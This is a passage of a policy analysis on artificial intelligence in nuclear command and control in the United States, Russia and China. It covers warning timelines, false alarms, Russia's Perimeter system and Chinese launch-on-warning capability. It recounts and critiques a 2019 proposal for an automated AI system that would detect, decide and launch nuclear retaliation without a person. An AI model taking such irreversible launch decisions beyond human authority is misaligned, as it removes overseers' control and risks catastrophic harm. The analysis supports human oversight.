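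Damage limitation is the reason most closely tied to speed. It means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear forces can do, by destroying them on the ground, intercepting them in flight or otherwise disabling them. Destroying them on the ground works best before the enemy launches, so a country that takes the mission seriously has a standing reason to go first, or at least to fire fast. The Arms Control Association (2026) relays an NBC News report, based on unnamed sources, that the new strategy will put less emphasis on damage limitation. Colby's own remarks also suggest this. He said that because both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that Washington seemed to be postponing the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time, without giving up the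 capability against either.

If doctrine drives the demand for AI, this shift should lead the Pentagon to buy less software for finding and quickly striking enemy missiles, and more for designing small strikes and predicting how an enemy would react to them. Outsiders will not be able to check this for some time, because the review is secret and budgets lag behind strategy by years.

### One decision-maker and a few minutes

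The president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. Advisers join a conference call and officers confirm the president's identity with a code, but neither the defense secretary nor any general has a veto. If software has distorted the evidence that reaches the president, the president can order a strike based on it without having to convince anyone else.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose detection and assessment take five minutes, connecting the president with advisers takes another five, and sending the order, authenticating it and launching takes five more. If planners also want U.S. missiles to be gone five minutes before the first impact, the president has only about ten minutes to decide. AI that cut detection and assessment to two minutes would increase that to about 13.

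If a submarine-launched missile arrives in 15 minutes, the same timetable runs five minutes too long, even with no time for the president to decide. Saving three minutes on assessment still leaves it two minutes too long. Faster assessment therefore helps most against the slower attack, where the president already has some time. In the faster attack, the silo-based missiles may be lost regardless of the software, and retaliation depends on submarines and a communications link that can still reach them.

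American officers have caught false alarms under similar time pressure. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers at NORAD and looked like a mass Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip generated warnings of missiles that did not exist. In both cases, officers checked the data coming directly from the satellites and radars and found no attack. An AI tool that saved minutes by showing officers only a single picture combining the sensor data would prevent them from making this check.

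### What Strategic Command wants from AI

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) sets out the five functions of NC3 listed in the 2022 review: warning and attack characterisation, adaptive planning, conferences for the president's decision, receiving and carrying out orders, and managing the forces. American doctrine puts the most strain on the first two, because launch under attack depends on quick and accurate warning, and limited options depend on planning that can adapt during a war. Resilient communications matter to any nuclear power that hopes to retaliate, so the need for them is not particular to American doctrine.

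The number of possibilities grows fastest in planning. Suppose a regional war offers ten groups of targets, and planners can spare each group or strike it with one of three kinds of weapon. Four choices for each group give 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. No staff could examine them all, but software could score them and pass a handful to the president. The president could choose freely among those options, though software would have mostly determined what they were. A list drawn up years in advance also restricts the president's choice, but people have had time to debate what goes on it.

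Strategic Command's leaders have consistently said they want AI but have been vague about where they would use it. At a defence intelligence conference in Omaha in October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, said AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. In his March 2025 statement to the Senate, he promised to speed up human decisions. He also said the command needed data scientists with AI expertise and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification, and that it saw "opportunities" to "bridge the gap" to using AI in the nuclear systems architecture. This wording suggests that the command had not yet put modern AI throughout that architecture.

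Cotton also drew up a roadmap for NC3 technology. The senator who opened Correll's confirmation hearing in October 2025 said the next commander would need to continue that work (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). Cotton wanted faster decisions, but in August 2026 Correll emphasized "expanding options" and giving the president "decision space for any conceivable escalation scenario". Neither he nor Colby mentioned AI in the remarks that Breaking Defense reported. AI might serve either aim, but a program that produces answers sooner gives the president more time only if he is not then expected to decide sooner.

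### Fielded, funded and discussed

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years (cited in Congressional Research Service 2025), including about $79 billion to modernise command, control, communications and early warning. The modernisation includes new infrared satellites to detect launches, new communications satellites, E-130J aircraft to replace the E-6Bs that relay orders to submarines, and a successor to the president's airborne command post. AI may later run on some of these systems, but buying them is not evidence of AI in NC3.

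Much of the existing system is too old to run newer forms of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, some from government. They agreed that older, rule-based AI already fuses data for early warning, and thought the government was probably exploring machine learning. They could not tell whether it was considering generative AI. They also saw an advantage in the old equipment, because it gives officials time to decide where AI belongs before anyone can install it.

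New AI could also enter nuclear command through conventional military systems. The Pentagon is building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services, and Hays writes that NC3 modernisation has to align with it. Conventional forces are adopting AI faster than nuclear command is. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. If conventional and nuclear systems share networks, a summary or target list that AI produced for a conventional commander can reach a nuclear commander. The workshop participants worried about this kind of spillover, in which people use a model's output for a purpose its designers never intended.

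Limited nuclear options add to the pressure for integration. Correll described his approach as "escalation maneuver", on a scale from non-kinetic tools through conventional weapons to a limited nuclear exchange and beyond. A commander who plans along the whole scale will want to compare a conventional strike with a small nuclear one on the same screen. A country that kept nuclear weapons only for retaliation would have much less use for that comparison.

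Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump began in 2025, would draw heavily on the same warnings. Infrared satellites and early-warning radars already serve both nuclear warning and missile defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the programme's command and control, which is still being developed. The case for speed is stronger in missile defence than in nuclear command, because a long-range missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes and an interceptor meant to hit it in that phase must launch almost at once.

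But interceptors and nuclear missiles need different alarm thresholds. Firing an interceptor at a false alarm mostly wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire at a real warhead may mean losing a city. If losing the city is 1,000 times as bad as wasting the interceptor, the defence should fire whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.001. In the earlier example, the threshold for a nuclear launch by a country with secure forces was 0.999. A track with a 0.05 chance of being a warhead should therefore trigger the interceptors but not a nuclear launch.

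A shared program that was tuned for the interceptors and reported only "threat" or "no threat" would send nuclear commanders many alarms they should ignore. It could avoid this by reporting a probability and keeping each sensor's raw data visible. Nobody has published the design, so this is a risk of sharing sensors, not a known flaw. The example also slightly understates the danger of false alarms for missile defence, since an interceptor that destroyed a harmless Russian space rocket could itself start a crisis.

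| Technology | Status in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based fusion of warning data | Fielded | Expert workshop |
| Pathfinder, NORAD's data-fusion tool | Fielded | Outside analysis |
| New warning and communications satellites, command aircraft | Funded and in development | Official budgets |
| Machine learning to classify missile tracks | In development in 2024; not known to be in service | Press reports |
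| Space-based interceptors for Golden Dome | First ground tests passed; flight tests planned for 2027 and 2028 | Officials' statements |
| AI in Golden Dome's command and control | Discussed | Officials' statements |
| AI to forecast an enemy's nuclear response | Discussed | Outside advocates |
| Automated retaliation | Proposed in 2019; contrary to stated policy | Outside advocates |

Even funding for the interceptors is uncertain. The administration asked for $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027 but put most of it in a separate spending bill, and in August the general in charge warned of a shortfall if Congress did not pass that bill, the Arms Control Association reports.

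### What policy and law rule out

The 2022 review's promise to keep a human in the loop is the broadest American limit on AI in nuclear command, because it covers actions critical to "informing" the president as well as those that carry out an order. The promise survived the change of administration in January 2025, at least for a time. Cotton repeated its wording to the Senate that March and added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. But the promise is executive policy, so a later president can drop it without asking Congress.

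Congress wrote a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to execute a president's decision. These safeguards mostly concern carrying out a launch order, and the passage that Hays quotes does not mention the analysis that persuades a president to give one. A language model could write a misleading assessment, or a program could cut a million strike options to five, without affecting any of the named safeguards. The section is also a statement of policy, and "should" is weaker than a ban.

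Neither text includes a way to judge a specific proposal. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding whether a particular use of AI in NC3 was acceptable, or for comparing it with a non-AI alternative. The pledge of human control that President Biden and China's leader made in November 2024 does not provide any either. No public rule sets the acceptable error rate for a new warning tool or how much of the raw data an officer must see.

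Congress may learn something from the current review because, as Liang notes, the law requires the executive branch to send it a summary of changes to the guidance on using nuclear weapons 60 days before they take effect. The summary could describe new limited options but omit the software that would help plan them.

### The argument over speed

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists with government or military experience, made the most radical case for speed. In *America Needs a 'Dead Hand'*, they argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI-enabled weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to respond. They warned that an enemy might come to believe it could strike before the United States could respond, and deterrence would then fail. They proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides,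 and directs strategic forces" (quoted in Field, *Strangelove redux*, 2019).

They also considered having the United States strengthen its ability to retaliate after an attack, adopt pre-emption, or station nuclear weapons near its adversaries' borders to push them into arms control talks. Field judges that they clearly preferred the AI system. It would have gone further than Perimeter, the semi-automated Soviet system designed to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. The American system would have acted on its own assessment of an incoming threat, without necessarily waiting for a detonation, so a false alarm could have started a war with no person involved.

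Michael Horowitz, who also argued that fear of losing the ability to strike second drives risky automation, raised several objections with Field. One was that there are no real attacks to train the system on, a problem better AI has not solved. He also thought the United States did not need the system because its secure second strike would let it retaliate even with less warning time. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike comes only after a first strike has landed.

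Lowther and McGiffin are right about that, but their automated system would not stop the first strike either. It would destroy targets in Russia or China, not the incoming warheads. It could save American cities only by deterring the attack, and the submarines already do that unless an enemy thinks it can cut them off from their orders. The United States can address that weakness with backup transmitters, relay aircraft and a clear line of succession, which, unlike an automated launch system, cannot start a war by mistake.

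Keeping a person in the system is only a partial safeguard. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not act on an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they acted on it without any, and afterwards told the researchers there had been supporting evidence. In a nuclear alert, an officer with the same bias might sincerely but wrongly report that a second sensor had confirmed the attack.

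Most specialists debate smaller steps. Shanahan accepts that some uses of AI could be stabilising, but judges overall that the risks of "significantly accelerating nuclear decision timelines" or of reducing human involvement in a launch probably outweigh the benefits (quoted in Peters 2026, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*). Scharre and Depp also see both opportunities and risks, and regard pledges of human control as a first step, with much work remaining. Herbert Lin's examples of useful AI, planning and predictive maintenance, mostly involve work that people can check before anyone relies on it. Whether people have time to check the work is a better way to separate useful applications from risky ones than the type of software, and the 2025 workshop drew a similar distinction.

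Workshop participants also questioned whether AI is the right way to gain time, since changes in doctrine or organisation might gain more. In the timetable above, faster assessment gives the president three extra minutes, while a decision to ride out any attack on the silos would remove the deadline. Supporters of launch under attack can fairly reply that an enemy would then know it could destroy 400 missiles on the ground. How much that matters depends on how much one trusts the submarines to survive. AI that helps an enemy find submarines would strengthen the case for launch under attack, but it would not make American warning any more reliable.

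Peters, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, rejects any machine authority over launches but thinks the Pentagon should use language models and other AI for the slower task of understanding escalation. His example is a conventional American attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model supplied with profiles of Chinese leaders, their objectives and the state of the forces might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, and a 20% chance of no response. It might also estimate a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

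This use avoids most of the objections to speed, since planners could run the model days before a decision. It is also the clearest case of American doctrine creating demand for AI, because a government that wants to fight a limited nuclear war, or keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear, has to predict where the other side will stop.

The percentages are the weak point, because it would take several hundred comparable crises to tell a true 2% risk from a true 4% one, and there have been only a few that are even roughly similar. The workshop put predictions of an adversary's behaviour among the riskier forms of decision support. Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. He has a point, since human planners have no better record to learn from. But nobody can yet show that AI would predict better than people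 in a nuclear war, and a figure like 2% may give a commander confidence that a worried adviser would not.

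## Russia: launch on warning and the Perimeter system

American planners have little official material for forecasting how Russia would respond to a limited strike. The main public text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, which President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024. It was still current in late 2026.

### What the doctrine permits

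The text lists five conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and two of them directly concern NC3. The first is met if Russia receives "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking it or its allies. The second is met if an enemy acts against critical state or military infrastructure in a way that would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. Neither requires the enemy to have used a nuclear weapon. A volley of conventional ballistic missiles could meet the first condition, and sabotage of a command post could meet the second.

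The doctrine does not define "reliable". It does not specify how many sensors must agree or what level of confidence is required, so if new software reported a 97% chance of an attack, the public text would not establish whether that was enough. The conditions also permit nuclear use without requiring it, which leaves the decision to the president. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and in June 2025 they destroyed strategic bombers at their bases. Both attacks arguably met the infrastructure condition, which was already in the 2020 version of the text, but Russia did not respond to either with nuclear weapons.

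A condition added in 2024 covers reliable data on a "massive launch" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that then cross the Russian border. Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues, six Russian security specialists who commented on the new text for the Russian International Affairs Council, note that the leadership will decide what counts as massive. One of them, Vadim Kozyulin, remarked that recent events could already have served as a pretext. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night. The condition therefore requires Russia to sort through many kinds of incoming aircraft and weapons, a task that suits AI and hardly existed when the danger was a few hundred ballistic missiles. This is an inference from the text, which does not mention AI.

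Russian strategists classify nuclear strikes by timing as first strikes, launch-on-warning strikes or retaliatory strikes (Carnegie Moscow Center, 2015). The Russian term for launch on warning, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, roughly means a retaliatory strike that meets the attack on its way. A purely retaliatory strike, *otvetnyy udar*, comes after the enemy's weapons have landed.

It is harder to say whether Russia relies on launch on warning or on retaliation after an attack. In 2018 Putin described the Russian concept as launch on warning. But Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher who has tracked Russian nuclear forces for decades, writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that from the early 1970s the Soviet Union planned mainly to ride out an attack and then retaliate. He adds that Russia by all indications still uses the command system built for that purpose. However, Carnegie Endowment's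 *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) points out that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly said it would rely on retaliation after an attack. Russia probably keeps both options and has never had to choose between them.

### Whether Russia would go first

Many Western officials believe that Russia would use a small nuclear weapon early in a war it was losing to frighten the other side into stopping, a strategy they call "escalate to de-escalate". Russia's doctrine gives this view some support, because one of its stated aims in a war is to end the fighting on "terms acceptable to the Russian Federation". The 2024 revision also loosened the condition for nuclear use in response to a conventional attack. According to Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly*, the 2020 version required the attack to jeopardize "the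 very existence of the state", while the 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

Podvig (2026) argues in *The limits of nuclear threats* that the documents act as a restraint. In autumn 2022, with its army retreating, Russia annexed the Ukrainian regions it held, apparently so that it could present their loss as a threat to the state. Most countries refused to recognise the annexation, foreign governments condemned the nuclear threats, and Russian officials fell back on the narrow conditions for nuclear use in their doctrine. Podvig thinks the doctrine's 2024 wording shows that Moscow knew its argument had been weak.

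Russia Matters puts less trust in the written doctrine. Russian forces had practised nuclear responses to territorial threats in war games for years before the doctrine allowed them. American intelligence agencies put the chance of nuclear use in 2022 as high as 50%, but Schwartz and Horowitz specify that this applied only if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The lines didn't collapse, so the estimate remains untested.

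War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* describes a 2010 dispute among Russian leaders. Nikolai Patrushev, the head of the Security Council, favoured pre-emption as an answer to fast American conventional weapons, but Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, did not find the threat credible. The argument may not be over, since Delaryd (2026), in *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl*, reports a finding by the Swedish defence research agency FOI that Russia may need to rethink its nuclear strategy. Putin's own remarks have been mixed. In October 2026 he called it essential that weapons of mass destruction never be used, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). Days later, Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argued that he was raising the threat of nuclear war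 to coerce others and did not want to fight one.

If Russia plans for early limited strikes, it has the same reason as the United States to want software that predicts when an opponent will stop escalating. Soviet engineers worked mostly on warning and retaliation, and some of their failures are instructive.

### VRYAN and the fear of a surprise attack

By the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In 1981 the KGB, under Yuri Andropov, began a worldwide effort to look for signs of one, and it fed its findings into a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "sudden nuclear missile attack". Nearly everything public about the model comes from defectors, East German files and a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015.

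According to that review, VRYAN weighed about 40,000 military, economic and political indicators and gave Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or 70 percent. By 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45. This could serve as a warning of attack only on the assumption that the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead. Soviet leaders already believed that, so the model's warnings partly reflected their own belief.

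The reports from abroad had a similar flaw. Moscow sent its intelligence stations lists of signs to look for, such as ministry lights burning late or unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said his colleagues reported alarming items they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

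Suppose, for example, that there are ten independent signs of an attack, and each appears 90% of the time before an attack and 50% of the time in ordinary weeks. In an ordinary week, about five will be present and five absent. An analyst who hears about all ten should lower the odds of an attack about 165-fold, because the five absent signs count heavily against it. An analyst who hears only about the five that are present, and does not know that the others are absent, will raise the odds about 19-fold. The error comes from the reports rather than the calculation, so a much better model would make the same mistake if it received the same reports.

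In November 1983, during an exercise called Able Archer, NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Some later historians, including Simon Miles, have found little sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack. No public evidence suggests that VRYAN predicted one that week. It contributed to the scare mainly by making an attack seem plausible for two years beforehand.

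### The alarm that Petrov doubted

Soviet commanders also feared that American missiles might arrive without warning, so they used satellites to watch the American missile fields. On 26 September 1983 the satellites reported one missile launch, then four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), which draws on an earlier Washington Post story. Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that received the satellite data. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm.

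Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was sound, and we can add it to the earlier calculation, in which an alarm during a crisis meant a 0.99 chance of attack. Suppose that only 1% of real first strikes would start with so few missiles, but 90% of false alarms would show so few. The odds of an attack then fall ninetyfold, from about 99 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, and the probability drops to about 0.52.

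This inference depended on Petrov's assumption that the United States would strike with everything or not at all. The Pentagon now openly wants more limited nuclear options, so a real attack might look much more like five missiles, and an officer or a program that relied on Petrov's rule could dismiss it as a false alarm.

If Soviet forces planned to ride out an attack, a confirmed alarm in the Petrov incident would more likely have led to a preparatory order than to a launch. The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war also assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on the warning. Podvig calls the episode more complicated than people usually think. The preparatory order is also the first step in the operation of the system best known as Perimeter.

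### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners also feared decapitation, since it could leave thousands of surviving weapons without orders. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, addressed this problem. Podvig explains that, strictly speaking, Perimeter is only one of several communication systems that can carry the launch order, and Dead Hand is a name for the whole approach to command. The steps in the table follow his account, and the sensor details come from *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

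| Step | Usual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary command | Leaders issue it after warning of a missile attack | Leaders presumably issue it when a crisis begins |
| Check for nuclear explosions | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors | The same |
| Check of links to the leadership | Links must be dead | Public accounts are unclear |
| Launch order | Officers in a protected bunker send it | Equipment sends it |
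| Broadcast | Command missiles fly over the country and transmit the order | The same |
| Launch | Surviving silo missiles fire without action by their crews | The same |

The preliminary command opens the channel through which a launch order can later pass, but it does not launch any missiles. If the leaders survive, they can still give the order or decide against it. If they are dead, the officers in the bunker acquire the authority to launch, but only once sensors have detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A false alarm from a satellite should therefore not give the officers that authority, because no explosions would follow.

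This is why the system might reduce the pressure to launch on warning. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command, argued after the Cold War that a leader facing an ambiguous alarm could activate Perimeter and wait. In the earlier formula, Perimeter lowers W, the loss from waiting during a real attack. Suppose F, the loss from launching on a false alarm, is 1,000 and W is also 1,000, with 900 of W coming from the fear that no order would get out. The threshold for launching is then 0.5. If Perimeter removed this fear, W would fall to 100 and the threshold would rise to about 0.91. Leaders facing the five-missile alarm, with a 0.52 probability of a real attack, should then wait, although they should launch if they don't have Perimeter. At a probability of 0.99, they should launch even with Perimeter, because it does not protect missiles in their silos.

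The safeguards can also fail together. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could both trip the sensors and cut the links to the leadership. If the preliminary command had already gone out in a crisis, the officers in the bunker would be the only remaining safeguard against a full retaliatory launch.

*Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) describes a Soviet proposal to remove those officers too. Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, but his account rests on an archival memo by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department. Belyakov complained that a plan for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under the plan, leaders would have switched the system to automatic when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially told the adversary that they had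 done so. Podvig knows of no documentary evidence that the Soviet Union ever ran the system that way. North Korea, by contrast, has put an automatic response into law.

The proposal to tell the adversary about Perimeter addressed a real weakness, since a secret system could retaliate after a decapitation strike but could hardly deter one. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, but the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s, mainly through the American analyst Bruce Blair, whose source was Yarynich. Until then, an American planner who thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had no reason to change that view. Secrecy did make the bunkers and command missiles harder to target, and the system could reassure Soviet leaders without anyone else knowing about it.

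An announcement would not have fully solved the problem. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that no state is likely to share the source code of such a system, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses, and that any state could gain by bluffing. However, their survey experiment on British politicians and citizens found that automated Russian threats can be somewhat more effective than ordinary ones.

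### Perimeter today

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) described large building works at Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals that is part of the system. Danwatch's reporters, working with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, had gathered more than two million Russian procurement documents. They found that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

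Podvig accepts the evidence that the bunker was upgraded but rejects the word "reactivated". The Dossier Center also published a photograph of a military unit's poster with a chronology of the bunker, which he reads as proof that the site never shut down. The commander of Russia's missile forces had told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Podvig sees no sign that the upgrade changed the bunker's function, and he considers it normal for a nuclear power to have a command post that can survive an attack. Even if the launch procedure had changed, purchases of steel and cable could not show it.

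The best evidence on automation is a claim by Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade after 2005. He wrote in a veterans' newspaper that the system can now work in both an "automated" mode, in which a person still takes the final step, and an "automatic" mode. Khodorkovsky thinks the difference is enormous, because a person can hesitate and check again. Podvig thinks it is small, and notes that the automatic option already existed in the 1980s. He argues that if an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, it matters little whether the officer or the system turns it.

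An incident that Podvig cites from Yarynich's book gives Khodorkovsky some support. The central command post of the missile forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. But those officers were working in peacetime and had good reason to doubt the message. An officer deep in a mountain, with dead phone lines and sensors indicating nuclear explosions, would have far less information to judge by.

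Podvig worries more about an earlier stage, when people assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Much of the assessment is already automated, and a leader who accepts its result without question adds little protection. Modern AI would also most naturally enter at this stage. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter itself as a hard-coded, rule-based system, and none of the public accounts mentions machine learning in it.

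### Satellites and radars

The warning data come from a network whose satellite half is weak. Podvig's posts, indexed in *Blog archive*, report that Russia had lost all its early-warning satellites by February 2015 and launched the first of a new type, called Tundra, that November. In *EKS*, Hendrickx attributes the delay to the economic collapse of the 1990s. Russia relied on leftover Soviet hardware, announced a new constellation in 1999 and signed the contract in 2002.

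Russia has launched six Tundra satellites, but outsiders cannot say with confidence how many work. They judge mostly by whether a satellite still corrects its orbit. In late December 2025, orbital data suggested perhaps one was working. A few days later Podvig posted that the satellites "may not be dead yet", and *Early warning*, the status page on his website, lists four as possibly operational in January 2026. Four should be enough to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites.

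The radars are in much better shape. The same page lists 15 in operation at 11 sites, one of them in Belarus. Eleven are the modern Voronezh type, and another is under construction. The large radar of Moscow's missile defence system also contributes.

Radars can't fully replace satellites, because they detect a missile much later. If a missile from the American Midwest takes 30 minutes to arrive, radar might detect it 15 minutes before impact. A satellite could detect it within about two minutes of launch, leaving about 28. If Russia needs five minutes to assess the warning and another five to send orders and launch, its leaders would have five minutes to decide with radar alone. AI that cut the assessment to two minutes would give them eight minutes, but a working satellite would give them about 18 without any AI.

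The gap in Russia's early-warning satellite coverage fits Podvig's view that Moscow does not depend on launching early, since a government that did would presumably have treated the loss of every satellite as an emergency. But this is weak evidence, because Hendrickx's history suggests that Russia wanted the satellites for years and could not produce them.

### What Russian analysts want from AI

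Russia's official doctrine contains nothing about AI in nuclear command. Outsiders know about Russian thinking mainly from the non-government experts in Saltini's survey. These experts are most comfortable with AI in narrow technical jobs, above all processing radar data, where they want it to help recognise types of target that older algorithms identify poorly. They also see uses for AI in predicting damage, planning retaliation and possibly sending launch orders semi-automatically. Some want to build AI into the whole command structure instead of adding it task by task. The experts generally agree that people should keep the central role in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

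This list suits a country that expects to ride out an attack. Little on it would specifically help Russia choose when to launch an early limited strike, although Saltini's reasoning from doctrine would predict such applications. But the sample is small, and any analysts working on first use would be unlikely to publish. Shortages of money and skills may also limit what Russia can build. Saltini notes that sanctions and the departure of specialists have hurt Russia's commercial AI sector, while the state continues to fund military projects.

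The Russian analysts consider radar processing a good place to start using AI because they think a malfunction there would do comparatively little harm. That is true of a radar that guards an airfield, but in the nuclear system, leaders use radar data to help decide whether to issue the preliminary command. When the satellites are not working, radars may be their only sensors.

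## China: no first use and faster warning

Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a way to wait when they doubted an alarm. For most of its nuclear history, China could wait without such a system because none of its plans called for a quick launch. In 1964, the year of its first nuclear test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It then kept a small arsenal and prepared to retaliate after an attack had landed. China still maintains that promise, but it has since built silos, satellites and radars that could let it respond in minutes.

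### A force that could wait

Mao Zedong wanted nuclear weapons so that other countries could not blackmail China with theirs. Cheng (2025) writes in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that Mao and his successors thought a "lean and effective" arsenal was enough for that. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the arsenal still held only about 290 warheads in 2019, a minority of them on missiles that could reach the American mainland.

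China stored its warheads apart from its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* goes through the stages of a crisis set out in China's 2008 defence white paper. A nuclear threat would put the missile force on alert, and crews would presumably fit any warheads still in storage. If a nuclear attack followed, the force would launch "a resolute counterattack".

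Early warning mattered little under this posture. Gorgoń (2026) points out in *Launch on warning* that a few extra minutes of notice change nothing for a country that plans to respond after the enemy's strike. Warning might have helped leaders reach a bunker, but crews could not have launched in half an hour whatever the sensors showed. A false alarm could therefore do little harm.

The posture required some missiles to survive an attack, and China relied on hiding them. It put many on trucks and dug tunnels to shelter them, so that an attacker could never be sure of having found them all. A country in that position has good reason to want AI for camouflage, damage assessment and communications that work after an attack, but little reason to want it for warning. This is an inference from the old posture, which China was already moving away from when modern AI arrived.

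### Silos, satellites and radars

Zhang writes that China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 600 warheads in July, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

Outside researchers found all three of China's new silo fields in 2021. Because silos cannot move, a missile in one must either be launched before an attack arrives or survive a strike aimed directly at it. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes a model of an American first strike in which China has filled its new silos with missiles that already carry warheads. In that scenario, no more than two or three intercontinental missiles would be expected to survive. The paper concludes that the silos would add little to China's ability to retaliate unless China could launch under attack and had better early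 warning.

The silos could still make sense for a country that meant to ride out an attack. An attacker would probably aim two warheads at each, so 320 silos could absorb 640 of the roughly 1,800 deployed US warheads, even if many were empty. The silos alone therefore don't show that China intends to launch on warning.

The sensors and the readiness of the force are better evidence. In a July 2025 study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, summarised by Gorgoń, David Logan and Phillip Saunders judged that China now has the three things it would need: sensors that can detect and track incoming missiles, forces that can launch within minutes, and a command chain that can decide in time. Estimates of China's warning satellites range from three to five. Logan and Saunders count at least seven large radars at six sites, and Chinese reports give their range as about 4,000 kilometres.

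Training has changed too. In one drill that Gorgoń describes, a brigade received warning of an incoming strike, fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the enemy warheads were due. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, claimed that units had cut their reaction times "from days and hours to minutes". But Cheng cites a 2024 SIPRI estimate that China had only about 24 warheads mounted on missiles. If that was right, most of the force could not have launched on warning at the time, even with better sensors.

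The radars detect an attack late. A warhead moving at about 7 kilometres per second covers 4,000 kilometres in less than ten minutes. If assessment takes five minutes and sending orders and launching take another five, as in the Russian example, radar alone would leave Chinese leaders no time to decide. If AI cut the assessment to two minutes, they would have between two and three minutes to decide. A working satellite would again give them about 18 minutes, without any AI.

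The satellites that would give China the most warning time are therefore also the weakest part of its warning system. Gorgoń notes that three satellites support only a rudimentary network and that losing one could blind it. Chinese analysts also say China needs more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence.

### Official wording and American assessments

The Chinese government has never said that it would launch before enemy warheads land. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 comes closest, describing a force with "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response" (quoted in Saalman). The white paper also repeats the no-first-use promise and commits China to keeping its forces at the minimum level its security requires. A defence ministry spokesman had restated the promise by February 2026, China Daily (2026) reported.

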